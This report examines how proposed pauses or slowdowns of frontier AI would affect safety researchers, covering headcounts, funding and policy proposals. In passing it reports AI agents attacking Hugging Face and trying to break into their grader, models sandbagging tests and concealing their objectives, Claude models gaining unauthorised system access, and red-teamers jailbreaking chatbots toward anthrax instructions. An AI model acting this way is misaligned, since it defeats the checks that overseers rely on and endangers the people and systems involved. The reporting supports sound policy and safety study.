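# What a slowdown or moratorium on frontier AI would do to safety expertise

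## Who does AI safety work, and what the proposed restrictions would stop

Governments and AI companies are debating whether to slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems. How would a slowdown or halt affect the people who know how to test, secure and correct these systems, and their knowledge?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Proposed restrictions on these companies include slowdowns, pauses and moratoriums. A slowdown, or pacing, lets capabilities improve at a deliberately lower rate. A pause stops the improvement for a time, and a moratorium formally bans specified frontier development until a set date or until some condition is met. All of these restrictions target capability research, which is work meant to make AI systems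 able to do more. Safety research has a different purpose, but it uses the same chips and models and often takes place at the same organizations, so a rule written against capability research can easily stop safety research too. How much it stops depends on details such as which computers the rule covers and how old a model must be before researchers may use it.

### What safety staff do, and what they need for it

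Safety expertise is the ability to evaluate AI systems for danger, secure them against theft and misuse, and align them with what their developers intend. Many people can do more than one of these, but the three kinds of work have different needs, and a restriction would affect some more than others.

Evaluators test what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. In the spring of 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the government, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a 32-step attack against a corporate network. The attack usually takes a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The models were much quicker, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). For a test like this, evaluators need access to the model, preferably before its public release, and enough computing power to run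 the attack many times. They also need a colleague who knows hacking well enough to tell a real success from a lucky one. They don't need to know how the developer trained the model.

Securing a model means preventing both theft and harmful use. The usual way to test the safeguards against harmful use is with a red team, a group that plays the attacker. The New York Times watched four members of the institute's red team try to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When the chatbot refused, the team ran its own algorithm, which sent thousands of automated questions and prompts until the chatbot eventually complied. The same team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The team gives its findings to the developer, whose engineers try to fix the problem and report back. This work therefore requires computing power for the attacks and ongoing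 communication with the developer, because only the company can fix the weaknesses that outsiders find.

Alignment work needs the most access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, described an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, which had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to break into the "grader", the program that scored their work. An alignment researcher studying such a case has to find out what in the training produced the behaviour, change it, retrain the model, and then establish that the behaviour is gone and not just harder to detect. That requires the training data, the model's weights (its internal numerical settings), a lot of computing power, and the colleagues who built the training process. Hardly anyone outside a frontier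 company can do this work on a frontier model.

Some of what all these people know is explicit knowledge, which they can write down and share. For example, the AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. The rest is tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people learn by doing the work with others and that documents do not convey. Suppose a model scores badly on a hacking test in Inspect. It may be unable to hack, the tester may have given it the wrong tools, or it may have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed, a possibility the institute also studies. Someone who has sat through hundreds of such runs will have a fair idea which explanation is right, but a newcomer with the same software will not. A restriction would leave the software available but could well prevent the runs from which newcomers would learn to make that judgement.

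### How many there are, and who pays them

No official register of AI safety staff exists, and counts vary widely. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed, listing organisations with an estimated headcount for each. It estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Sorted by employer, the entries split roughly as follows.

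| Employer | Technical staff | Non-technical staff | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta) | 90 | 20 | The companies' investors and customers |
| Government bodies | 50 | 85 | Taxpayers |
| Universities | 130 | 55 | University budgets and research grants |
| Non-profits, start-ups and independent researchers | 330 | 330 | Mostly philanthropic donors; investors in the case of start-ups |

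On this list, only about one technical safety researcher in seven works for a large developer. More than half work in small organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models and has 31 people, and Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models and has 29.

The figures are guesses, as the author told readers who asked. For each organisation, the author looked at the team page, LinkedIn and the group's publications, then chose a number that felt right. One reader objected that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 members, against 30 on the list. Another noticed that each new edition also raised the figures for earlier years, and estimated from this that the current figures were probably too low by 50 to 100 per cent. The author agreed that the company figures in particular could be too low, because the list leaves out staff who work on safety only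 part of the time. If the second reader is right, the whole field had around two thousand people in 2025.

A 2026 count covers only the companies and is far higher. Olson (2026) produced it for a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. The web article *Safety's rounding error* reports her tally as roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 employees. Two or three of them are at xAI and about 200 are at OpenAI, where the 2025 list has 25 people, technical and non-technical together. Hiring could explain some of this eightfold gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions. A company can count alignment researchers, red-teamers, content moderators and policy staff as safety staff, and Olson's tally does not include a rule for whom to count. The narrower count is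 more useful for judging what a restriction would do to scarce skills, because a company can replace a policy officer or a moderator more easily than someone who can retrain a misbehaving frontier model.

The teams are small by either count. If thirty people hold most of a company's expertise in some branch of alignment, the company suffers a serious loss when five of them leave.

Britain has the strongest government team. The AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, a budget of £66 million a year, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. The New York Times put its whole workforce at roughly 100 in May 2026, so one of the two figures is imprecise. Apart from senior leaders, its employees earn at most £145,000. Many of them turned down packages worth millions at AI companies, and some call their time at the institute a "tour of duty". Such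 people would presumably not leave in a slowdown just for higher pay elsewhere. But those on a tour of duty will eventually leave anyway, and the institute will have to replace them.

It is less clear how much the institute's staff know about how companies build their models. The institute describes its access to developers' methods as privileged, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained and created. Both may be true if companies discuss their general approach but withhold the details. In that case, the institute's experts are first-rate evaluators and red-teamers who get less practice in alignment work on frontier training itself.

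The American counterpart is much smaller, and in trouble. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. A new director lasted only days in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months. The centre has had no permanent leader since, and it has stopped publishing its research. The 2025 list gives it ten staff, though that list is uncertain. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. If the count of ten is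 roughly right, the centre would lose much of its expertise with them. This turmoil happened during an AI boom and was not caused by any restriction on AI, so if safety staff leave during a pause, the pause may not be the cause of every departure.

### What the proposals contain

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public letter asking the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions for controlling the speed of "automated AI development". They mean AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The companies believe they could be close to this, and the signatories warn that capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

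*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the letter had 1,134 signatories on the day it came out. The letter's website later gave 1,171, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed it, put the number at about 1,337. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. The signatories want the option of a slowdown to exist, but they are not asking anyone to slow down now. They want this option because they think no company or country will slow down while its rivals press on.

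The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and several people who lead safety work, such as Anca Dragan at Google and Summer Yue at Meta. They outnumber Olson's 373 safety staff by about three to one. Even allowing for the companies she left out, most signatories must work on something other than safety, and many presumably do the research that a restriction would stop. That is some evidence that some capability researchers would not see a slowdown as harming them. The signatures don't show how many would stay through a long one, because signing is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a career.

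A week after the letter, a small research group, the AI Futures Project, published four ways for the US government to do what the signatories had in mind. The group acknowledges that the paper is a quick sketch, the product of "the better part of a week". *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting with the simplest measure, a temporary pause, as a stopgap. The next step would be either a rule on how companies divide their computing power or a rule on which AI models may help with AI research, but not both. The group's preferred option is a ceiling on risk, judged by outside assessors, though this takes the longest to prepare.

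Amodei's plan of September 2026 is milder. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting" and that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. First, each frontier company would give a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify their compliance. Amodei argues that current models give researchers plenty to study in the time gained.

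In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated that stopping or pausing development is infeasible and undesirable. He also reported that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the oldest and most severe of the proposals. It is a draft treaty, published in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave training below 10²² unrestricted. It would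 also ban research that would lead towards superintelligence, since better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

The table sets out what each proposal would stop and what would remain open to safety staff.

| Proposal | What it would stop | What safety staff could still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, option 1: temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models, including those a company keeps to itself. One way to enforce it is to require that all computing power serve outside customers | Under that rule, query existing models as any customer does. Company staff could run no experiments on company computers |
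| AI Futures Project, option 2: minimum shares of computing power | Most capability research. For example, 70% of computing power goes to customers and 25% to safety research | Use a quarter of the company's computing power, on condition that they publish the results and most of the code |
| AI Futures Project, option 3: older models only | AI research with the help of any model that finished training less than about nine months ago | Carry on. They could use the newest models only if the rule makes an exception for testing, safety research and monitoring |
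| AI Futures Project, option 4: ceiling on risk | Any activity that takes a company over the limit, for example a 1% existential risk per month | Nearly everything, and also assess the companies' risk from inside |
| Amodei, step 1: embedded evaluators | Nothing by itself | Examine training processes as well as finished models, with access like an employee's |
| Amodei, step 2: coordination among democracies | Progress beyond limits that the companies agree on | Carry on, under common safety standards |
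| Amodei, step 3: global coordination | The same, in as many countries as will join and allow checks | Carry on |
| Scher and colleagues: international agreement | Training above 10²⁴ operations, unapproved training above 10²², and research that leads towards superintelligence | Study existing models, train small ones freely, and train medium-sized ones by approved methods |

### Where a rule on computing power would leave safety research

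Option 1 shows how easily a restriction can stop people it isn't meant to stop. The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a pause by requiring companies to devote all their computing power to inference (running finished models to answer requests) for outside customers. This would be simple to audit because any chip not serving a customer would sit idle. Companies would run no experiments, so auditors would not have to determine what any experiment was for.

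Under the 100 per cent rule, alignment researchers at a company with 100,000 chips would have none. They could read, write and analyse existing results, but they could not retrain a model to see whether an unwanted behaviour goes away, or run an automated red team against an unreleased version. Under option 2, the same company would give 70,000 chips to customers and 25,000 to safety research, leaving 5,000 for everything meant to raise capabilities. Option 2 is a safety compute floor, a rule that guarantees safety research a minimum share of a company's computing power. Both rules give customers at least 70,000 chips and nearly eliminate capability research, but only option 2 gives safety researchers any chips.

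The AI Futures Project would like a pause to include a safety compute floor, a minimum share of computing power that companies must spend on safety research, if possible. It leaves the floor out of the simplest version of its proposal because auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capability research. Option 2 addresses this by requiring companies to publish the research, so a company that used its safety share to make its models more capable would bear the whole expense and give its competitors the benefit. The floor would begin low, at perhaps 5 per cent, so that little harm would follow if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and rise towards 25 per cent as the auditors gained experience. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating computing power to safety non-profits. It is unclear whether these rules would withstand determined evasion. The publication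 requirement also has a drawback, because a company may not want to use its real production code in experiments that it has to publish. Safety staff would then practise on something less like the system they are supposed to make safe.

The 100 per cent rule would affect some employers much more than others. Researchers at METR and at universities are outside customers, so they could keep querying released models throughout the pause. The British institute has its own computing power. These groups would lose the supply of new models to test before release. Safety staff inside the companies, who are a minority of the field on every available count, would lose nearly all their experiments. They are also the people who have the training data and the weights, so the rule would stop much of the alignment work that only insiders can do, even though it would spare most safety staff.

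The rule on older models does less damage. If the government makes no exception for safety research, safety staff, like everyone else, have to work with AI assistants at least nine months behind the best. The AI Futures Project would prefer an exception, and would give it up only if it made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Anthropic has adopted something similar on a very small scale. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Since the wait applies to capability research, safety staff could have the new model to themselves for two weeks. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve its alignment work, which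 if anything gave safety staff more to do than usual.

Some of these proposals would create work for evaluators faster than anyone is training them. A ceiling on risk depends on several independent assessors who have employee-level access to every frontier company and can estimate the probability of disaster over some future period. The compute rules also require auditors inside the companies, though their work would be more mechanical. METR, which Amodei names as an example of an embedded evaluator, had about 31 people on the 2025 list. The AI Futures Project lists the need for competent third parties as a weakness of its preferred option. It also concedes that companies trying to stay under a monthly limit might neglect long-term alignment research. A regime like this could employ many evaluators while long-term alignment researchers moved into other work.

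The draft treaty poses a harder problem because safety researchers could take apart models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, but could not train similar ones to see what a change in the method would do. Those two models took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, somewhat above the legal limit. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used approved methods and no new ones. Scher and colleagues want the research ban to be as narrow as possible, and estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would interview these people, including alignment researchers who know how to train large models, to check that they were not doing forbidden work.

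One of the conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the treaty's restrictions is a strong alignment field with a record, over years, of solving alignment problems. Researchers would have to build that record while large-scale training is illegal. This may be possible if existing models and small new ones are good enough to learn on. If they are not, the treaty could hold back the progress needed to end it.

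The proposals also differ in how long they would last, which matters as much as what they forbid. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted alone, so a domestic restriction could gain at most about a year. Scher and colleagues put the figure for an American pause at around six months. An international agreement could last for years, and the treaty Scher and colleagues propose could last for decades. Few researchers would lose their skills in six months, but over twenty years most of today's experts would retire or change careers, and any tacit knowledge that survived would be in people they had trained in the meantime.

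### Where American legislation stands

No federal law yet limits the pace of frontier development in the United States. Instead, the companies reached a voluntary pact with the White House in September 2026. Amodei notes that the pact advocates steps similar to embedded evaluation, but according to ABC News, the administration had not said by early November how it would monitor the companies.

States have led on AI regulation so far, and politicians in Washington have been arguing about whether federal law should override state law. In his November essay, Amodei outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier generally. He wants the law to set mainly minimum requirements, with states free to go further in most areas. Lotz reported at the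 end of November that calls for new restrictions were growing as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift.

In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill that deals directly with the government's own experts. The measure, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would write the federal testing centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). It is meant to better protect the centre from changes in White House policy, but would not by itself persuade anyone to become its director.

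## The case that a restriction would drain safety expertise

Supporters of a pause usually say that safety researchers need more time. Critics answer that a pause would leave those researchers with worse models to study, less money, fewer colleagues and eventually no successors. These are separate claims, and which of them hold depends on the restriction. A three-month pause at one company could drive away some of its staff without deterring students from entering the field, while a twenty-year treaty could deter many.

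### Learning from strong models

In 2023 the Center for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate on pausing AI. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed a pause, arguing that alignment research depends on feedback. Nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers watch what a model does, correct it and watch again. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. Belrose thought researchers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so they had little left to learn from it.

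Belrose believed that the field had been through a similar period before. Until GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on. They worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and ran small experiments in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. In her account, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had admitted that its efforts failed, the research programme that the computer scientist Stuart Russell started in 2016 had little bearing on modern systems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had aged badly. She thought some of this work had done harm by teaching researchers misleading ways of thinking about AI. She expected that during a pause, plausible but false ideas would again become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

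If she is right, the damage would not show up in the number of researchers. The field could keep all of them and still lose skill, because they would be growing more confident in methods that don't work.

Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that Bostrom had got some things right and had described something like the direction alignment research later took. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate, concludes that Bostrom made some useful theoretical points, but that most of the book's guesses about practical research now seem outdated. That conclusion supports a good deal of Belrose's argument. But the lack of strong models may not be the only reason progress was slow. The field was also tiny, with only about 400 people even in 2022.

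A bigger problem with the comparison is that researchers before 2020 had no strong models, while researchers in a pause would have whatever existed when it began. Belrose therefore needs her other premise, that researchers have little left to learn from existing models. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, disagreed in 2023 and thought researchers could learn a huge amount from the models of the day. By 2026 the premise looked plainly wrong, because models were still misbehaving in ways researchers could study. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

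Even so, some of the newer misbehaviour supports Belrose's argument. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Researchers confined to GPT-4 since 2023 would have had much less of this behaviour to study. How much they could still have learned depends on whether results from one model carry over to a stronger one, which recent experiments have begun to measure.

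One reply accepts Belrose's point about feedback but proposes pausing later. Under what *Pause For Thought* calls a "surgical pause", development would continue until just before AI becomes dangerous, so that researchers could spend the pause working with the best models they can safely have. If China were two years behind at that point, the pause could last just under two years. However, people may not recognise that point or know how large the lead is.

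The feedback argument is strongest against the draft treaty, because the treaty's limits on training could last for decades. In 2023, Belrose predicted approval rules like the treaty's. Governments, Belrose expected, would insist on approving safety research in case it also raised capabilities, and would slow it down as drug regulators slow medical research. The argument also applies to company staff under the rule that gives every chip to customers. It is weak against Amodei's plan or a safety compute floor, because both let safety staff keep training and correcting models. In a six-month pause, they would miss six months of new models, which would set back their work, but hardly to where it was in 2019.

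### Money

AI companies pay their safety staff from revenue and investment, and a restriction could reduce both. These staff are a minority of the field, but their jobs are disproportionately important because outsiders can't easily take over their alignment work.

Anthropic's accounts show that the pressure would come more from its commitments to buy computing power than from its payroll. The company spent $1.7 billion on employees in a single quarter, or $107,000 per worker per month, according to Kabir (2026), *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*. Its share prospectus, cited in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, shows that it had $131 billion on hand, enough to cover the entire payroll at that rate for about 19 years. But it has also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, six times what it has on hand, and it made those commitments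 expecting rapid growth.

A pause might not reduce revenue at first, because customers would keep paying for existing models and the 100 per cent rule would leave more chips to serve them. Revenue is at greater risk when one company pauses and its rivals release something better. Anthropic faced a milder version of this in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue rose 45 per cent in three months to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considered that disappointing by the company's standards and attributed it partly to its models having slipped relative to the competition. If a few months of weaker models can slow sales, a year without new ones could hurt them far more.

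Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable, now includes this reasoning. An earlier version committed the company to reducing risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others carried on, responsible developers "would lose their ability to do safety research". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this collective action problem as the company's main justification for the change. The argument is convenient for a company that would rather not stop. It may still be correct, but only about a pause that rivals don't join.

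A company short of money could cut its safety staff without losing a product, but it wouldn't save much. If Olson's figure of 3.4 per cent of employees held for Anthropic's payroll, its safety staff would cost about $58 million a quarter, or a third of one per cent of revenue. The company would be more tempted to take away the chips they use for experiments, because it could sell that computing power to customers the same day. Safety researchers could therefore keep their salaries but lose their experiments, which would harm their skills in the way Belrose described.

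Governments can also reduce an AI company's revenue without restricting its research. In 2026, Anthropic had to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Fortune (2026) reported a warning that such orders have a "chilling effect" on research, since a company may hesitate to release its next model if an order could cost it billions. But the suspension was too short to show how a long loss of income would affect a safety team.

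Falling share prices would spread the effect to people outside the companies. Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November 2026 and closer to $1 trillion nine days later, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. No pause was in force then, and investors would presumably mark down a company much further if the law forbade it to improve its product. Employees who hold shares would lose money, and so would non-profits whose donors hold them, but universities and government institutes would hardly be affected.

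### Staff who move to rivals

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* describes what could happen if one company paused alone. The people who train its frontier models would have little to do. They tend to have long records and high standing in the company, so they could rally their colleagues against the decision, as OpenAI's staff rallied when the board dismissed Altman in 2023. They could also join a rival and speed up its work with what they know. A company that expected this would avoid pausing, and one that paused anyway would keep losing people to companies that hadn't. One reader added that paying staff in shares makes the problem worse, because shares are a claim on future profits and lose much of their value when capability work stops.

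The essay's author admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how the companies govern themselves. Another reader thought the disruption would be smaller than the essay suggests, because only a fairly small number of researchers would need new projects. Software companies often move people between very different teams, and people who maintain servers or clean data can do the same work whatever the research is for.

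Recent moves show how readily capability researchers change employers. In July 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder within a year to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, reportedly to work at OpenAI on AI that improves AI. Meta spent heavily on recruits, several of whom soon left. In 2025 it had hired away the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist. All these people left companies that were trying to develop AI faster. Some researchers also believe their skills will command a premium only until AI can do more of the work, which gives them a strong reason not to sit out a pause.

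The threat has probably grown with the companies. Anthropic began as a small group of researchers who were mainly worried about safety, and now has more than 5,000 employees. A source told Axios that Amodei was concerned about people joining for the money.

This argument concerns capability staff. It is much harder to make about safety staff, whose work would continue if their company paused voluntarily. Losing their chips would give them a motive to leave, since top researchers told Axios that they care about computing power and the freedom to follow their own approach as well as pay. But the rule that took away their chips would be a government rule binding every American frontier company at once, so no domestic rival could offer them anything better. If an alignment researcher did move to another company's alignment team, the first company would lose an expert, but the field would lose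 one only if the researcher switched to capability work or left AI altogether.

Safety researchers have been leaving AI companies for years, even without a restriction. In the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, resignations had decimated the company's staff working on the safety of highly capable future systems (Fortune, 2024). Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safety research in February 2026, writing that it is hard "to truly let our values govern our actions" (CNN, 2026). By August, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics, two people who had previously led safety or alignment teams, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems.

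The people who explained their departures in detail in 2026 complained that AI development was moving too fast. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in late August, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew worldwide attention, complained that its staff were "locked in a race to get there first", according to Fortune (2026). Coxon was not a safety researcher. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, which retold interviews from New York Magazine, described a capability researcher who had joined from OpenAI four months earlier and had come to fear the models the company was about to train.

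OpenAI's decision in August 2026 to pause some of its model work is the nearest thing to a test. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that without the pause even more of the company's researchers would leave. That is the reverse of what *Employee Incentives* predicts, though it is one outsider's opinion about a partial pause. The resignation letters are a skewed sample, because people who quit in protest are more likely to publish their reasons than people who leave for a better offer. The letters do establish that companies lose safety staff over fast development, so any loss predicted from a pause has to be compared with the loss already happening.

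### Researchers who leave for other countries

Researchers could avoid a national pause by emigrating. Karnofsky raised this in 2023 as a danger of what he called a partial pause. He would have preferred to stop frontier development everywhere, but he feared that campaigning for this might instead produce rules in only some countries, and that many researchers would move elsewhere to keep building larger models. He also worried that rules might be so badly enforced that they worked as an honour system, with people who cared about the risks dropping out of AI development while others raced ahead. Still, Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, thought an American moratorium with public support would probably do good even without international enforcement, though he had very little confidence in that judgement.

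Belrose made a similar prediction but specified that the researchers who care least about safety would be the ones to leave. They might not have to move, since they could work remotely for a foreign company. On this account, the country that pauses would keep its safety experts, but the most capable models would be built abroad, at companies with few safety staff. The people who knew how to examine such models would be left with older ones, and after a few years their skills would fit systems that no longer mattered much.

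It is hard to say how many researchers would leave. The moves Axios described were between American companies, and changing employers in San Francisco is a much smaller step than taking a job in China. A national rule would remove most of the destinations that researchers have actually chosen. Britain's institute and other foreign employers could still hire safety researchers who had lost access to experiments, but that would hurt the United States more than the field.

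An international agreement would keep researchers from escaping the restriction by emigrating, but it might drive the work underground. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an essay by a pause supporter who became more doubtful, reports a conversation with antra, a contributor to the research group Anima Labs. Antra called the hope of doing the science during a pause a "pipe dream". Antra argued that the rewards for cheating would be enormous, that AI is useful even to someone who keeps it secret, and that capability research needs less computing power than people assume. Antra therefore expected the threat of serious regulation to scatter the work at once, and thought no ban on training could hold for more than three or four years. Safety staff would again be studying the legal models while the dangerous ones were developed elsewhere. Antra offered no evidence for the three-or-four-year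 limit, and the essay describes the conversation as casual. The worry is still reasonable for a treaty meant to last decades, but it matters much less for a six-month pause, which would end before a hidden project got far.

### Students

The last part of the argument is that a restriction would deter people from joining the field. Students choosing a speciality have to guess what jobs there will be in five or ten years. If the law forbids building better models, AI may look like a closed field, and talented students will pick something else. Current experts would then have nobody to train. Proponents of this argument usually cite nuclear engineering as a precedent.

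A short restriction would hardly deter students from entering the field, because a student who starts a doctorate during a six-month pause will finish it years after the pause has ended. Under a treaty of indefinite length, however, few students would be eager to join a profession whose members had to attend the government interviews that Scher and colleagues propose, unless the treaty also offered secure jobs in safety research.

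The field is currently open to newcomers. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists programmes that accept outsiders and are free or cover participants' costs. Most require neither a doctorate nor previous publications in machine learning. By October, many had closed applications for the winter. A recent addition is a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders, lasting from six weeks to six months. Such residencies depend on a company having money, computing power and experienced staff to spare, so a restriction that reduced these resources could end the residencies long before any student changed career plans.

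*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk after Coxon resigned and the heads of frontier companies called for a slowdown in September 2026. Some newly worried people may train as safety researchers. Others may conclude that the work is hopeless, or that they would rather protest outside the companies than work in them. Enrolment figures for the following years would help show which response is more common, but they would only reflect how students react to the prospect of a restriction. Students could react quite differently to a law that actually stopped frontier development for a decade.

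## The case that a restriction would preserve or enlarge safety expertise

Belrose's 2023 argument against a pause assumed that researchers had little left to learn from the models of the day. Some supporters of a slowdown agree that this was true then but say it no longer is. They also think a restriction could enlarge the safety field, because capability researchers would have time for safety work and checking that companies obey the new rules would take more people.

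### More to study than researchers have time for

Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

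Amodei and Belrose therefore agree that alignment researchers learn from strong models, but Belrose thought the field lacked models worth studying, while Amodei thinks it lacks time to study the ones it has. Suppose that a thorough investigation of a model takes six months and that the company trains a better model every two months. By the time the investigators finish, the company has trained three better models. During a pause, they could finish the investigation, try a correction, and find out whether it worked, which is the feedback cycle that Belrose wanted to protect.

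Anthropic's recent security incidents suggest that its researchers have plenty to work on. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had already described both problems in its system cards, the reports it publishes on how its models performed in testing, but had not managed to fix them. Its in-depth analysis was still under way a month after it reported the incidents. More time might not have solved the problems, but the researchers were not held back by a lack of new models.

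Amodei is not a neutral judge, since his verdict on 2023 excuses Anthropic for having carried on then. His call to slow down now is more believable because it goes against the company's commercial interest, although Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

Some critics think a year or two is far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's view that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI systems help with the research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei's own metaphor of an almost endless gold mine also implies that researchers would stay busy for much longer than two years. He opposes a full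 pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first and because he doesn't want to lose its benefits. Neither reason implies that safety researchers would run out of things to learn.

### Research as the purpose of the pause

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, published an essay in March 2026 on what he calls capability restraint. He distinguishes "red-lighting" (stopping dangerous development) from "green-lighting" (letting it continue once it is safe enough). Rules that only stop development can easily stop the research that the pause was supposed to make time for. Carlsmith considers alignment research on actual AI systems the key goal of restraint, and wants the rules to leave researchers the models and computing power to do it.

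Carlsmith puts so much weight on this because he doubts that a restriction could last for decades. Governments can monitor chips fairly well, but not ideas. He cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, with fewer people and chips devoted to it, and Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could maintain one for at least a few years. The researchers would need to have made progress by the time it ended. If the restriction had taken away their chips for three years, they would face much the same problem as before and be out of practice.

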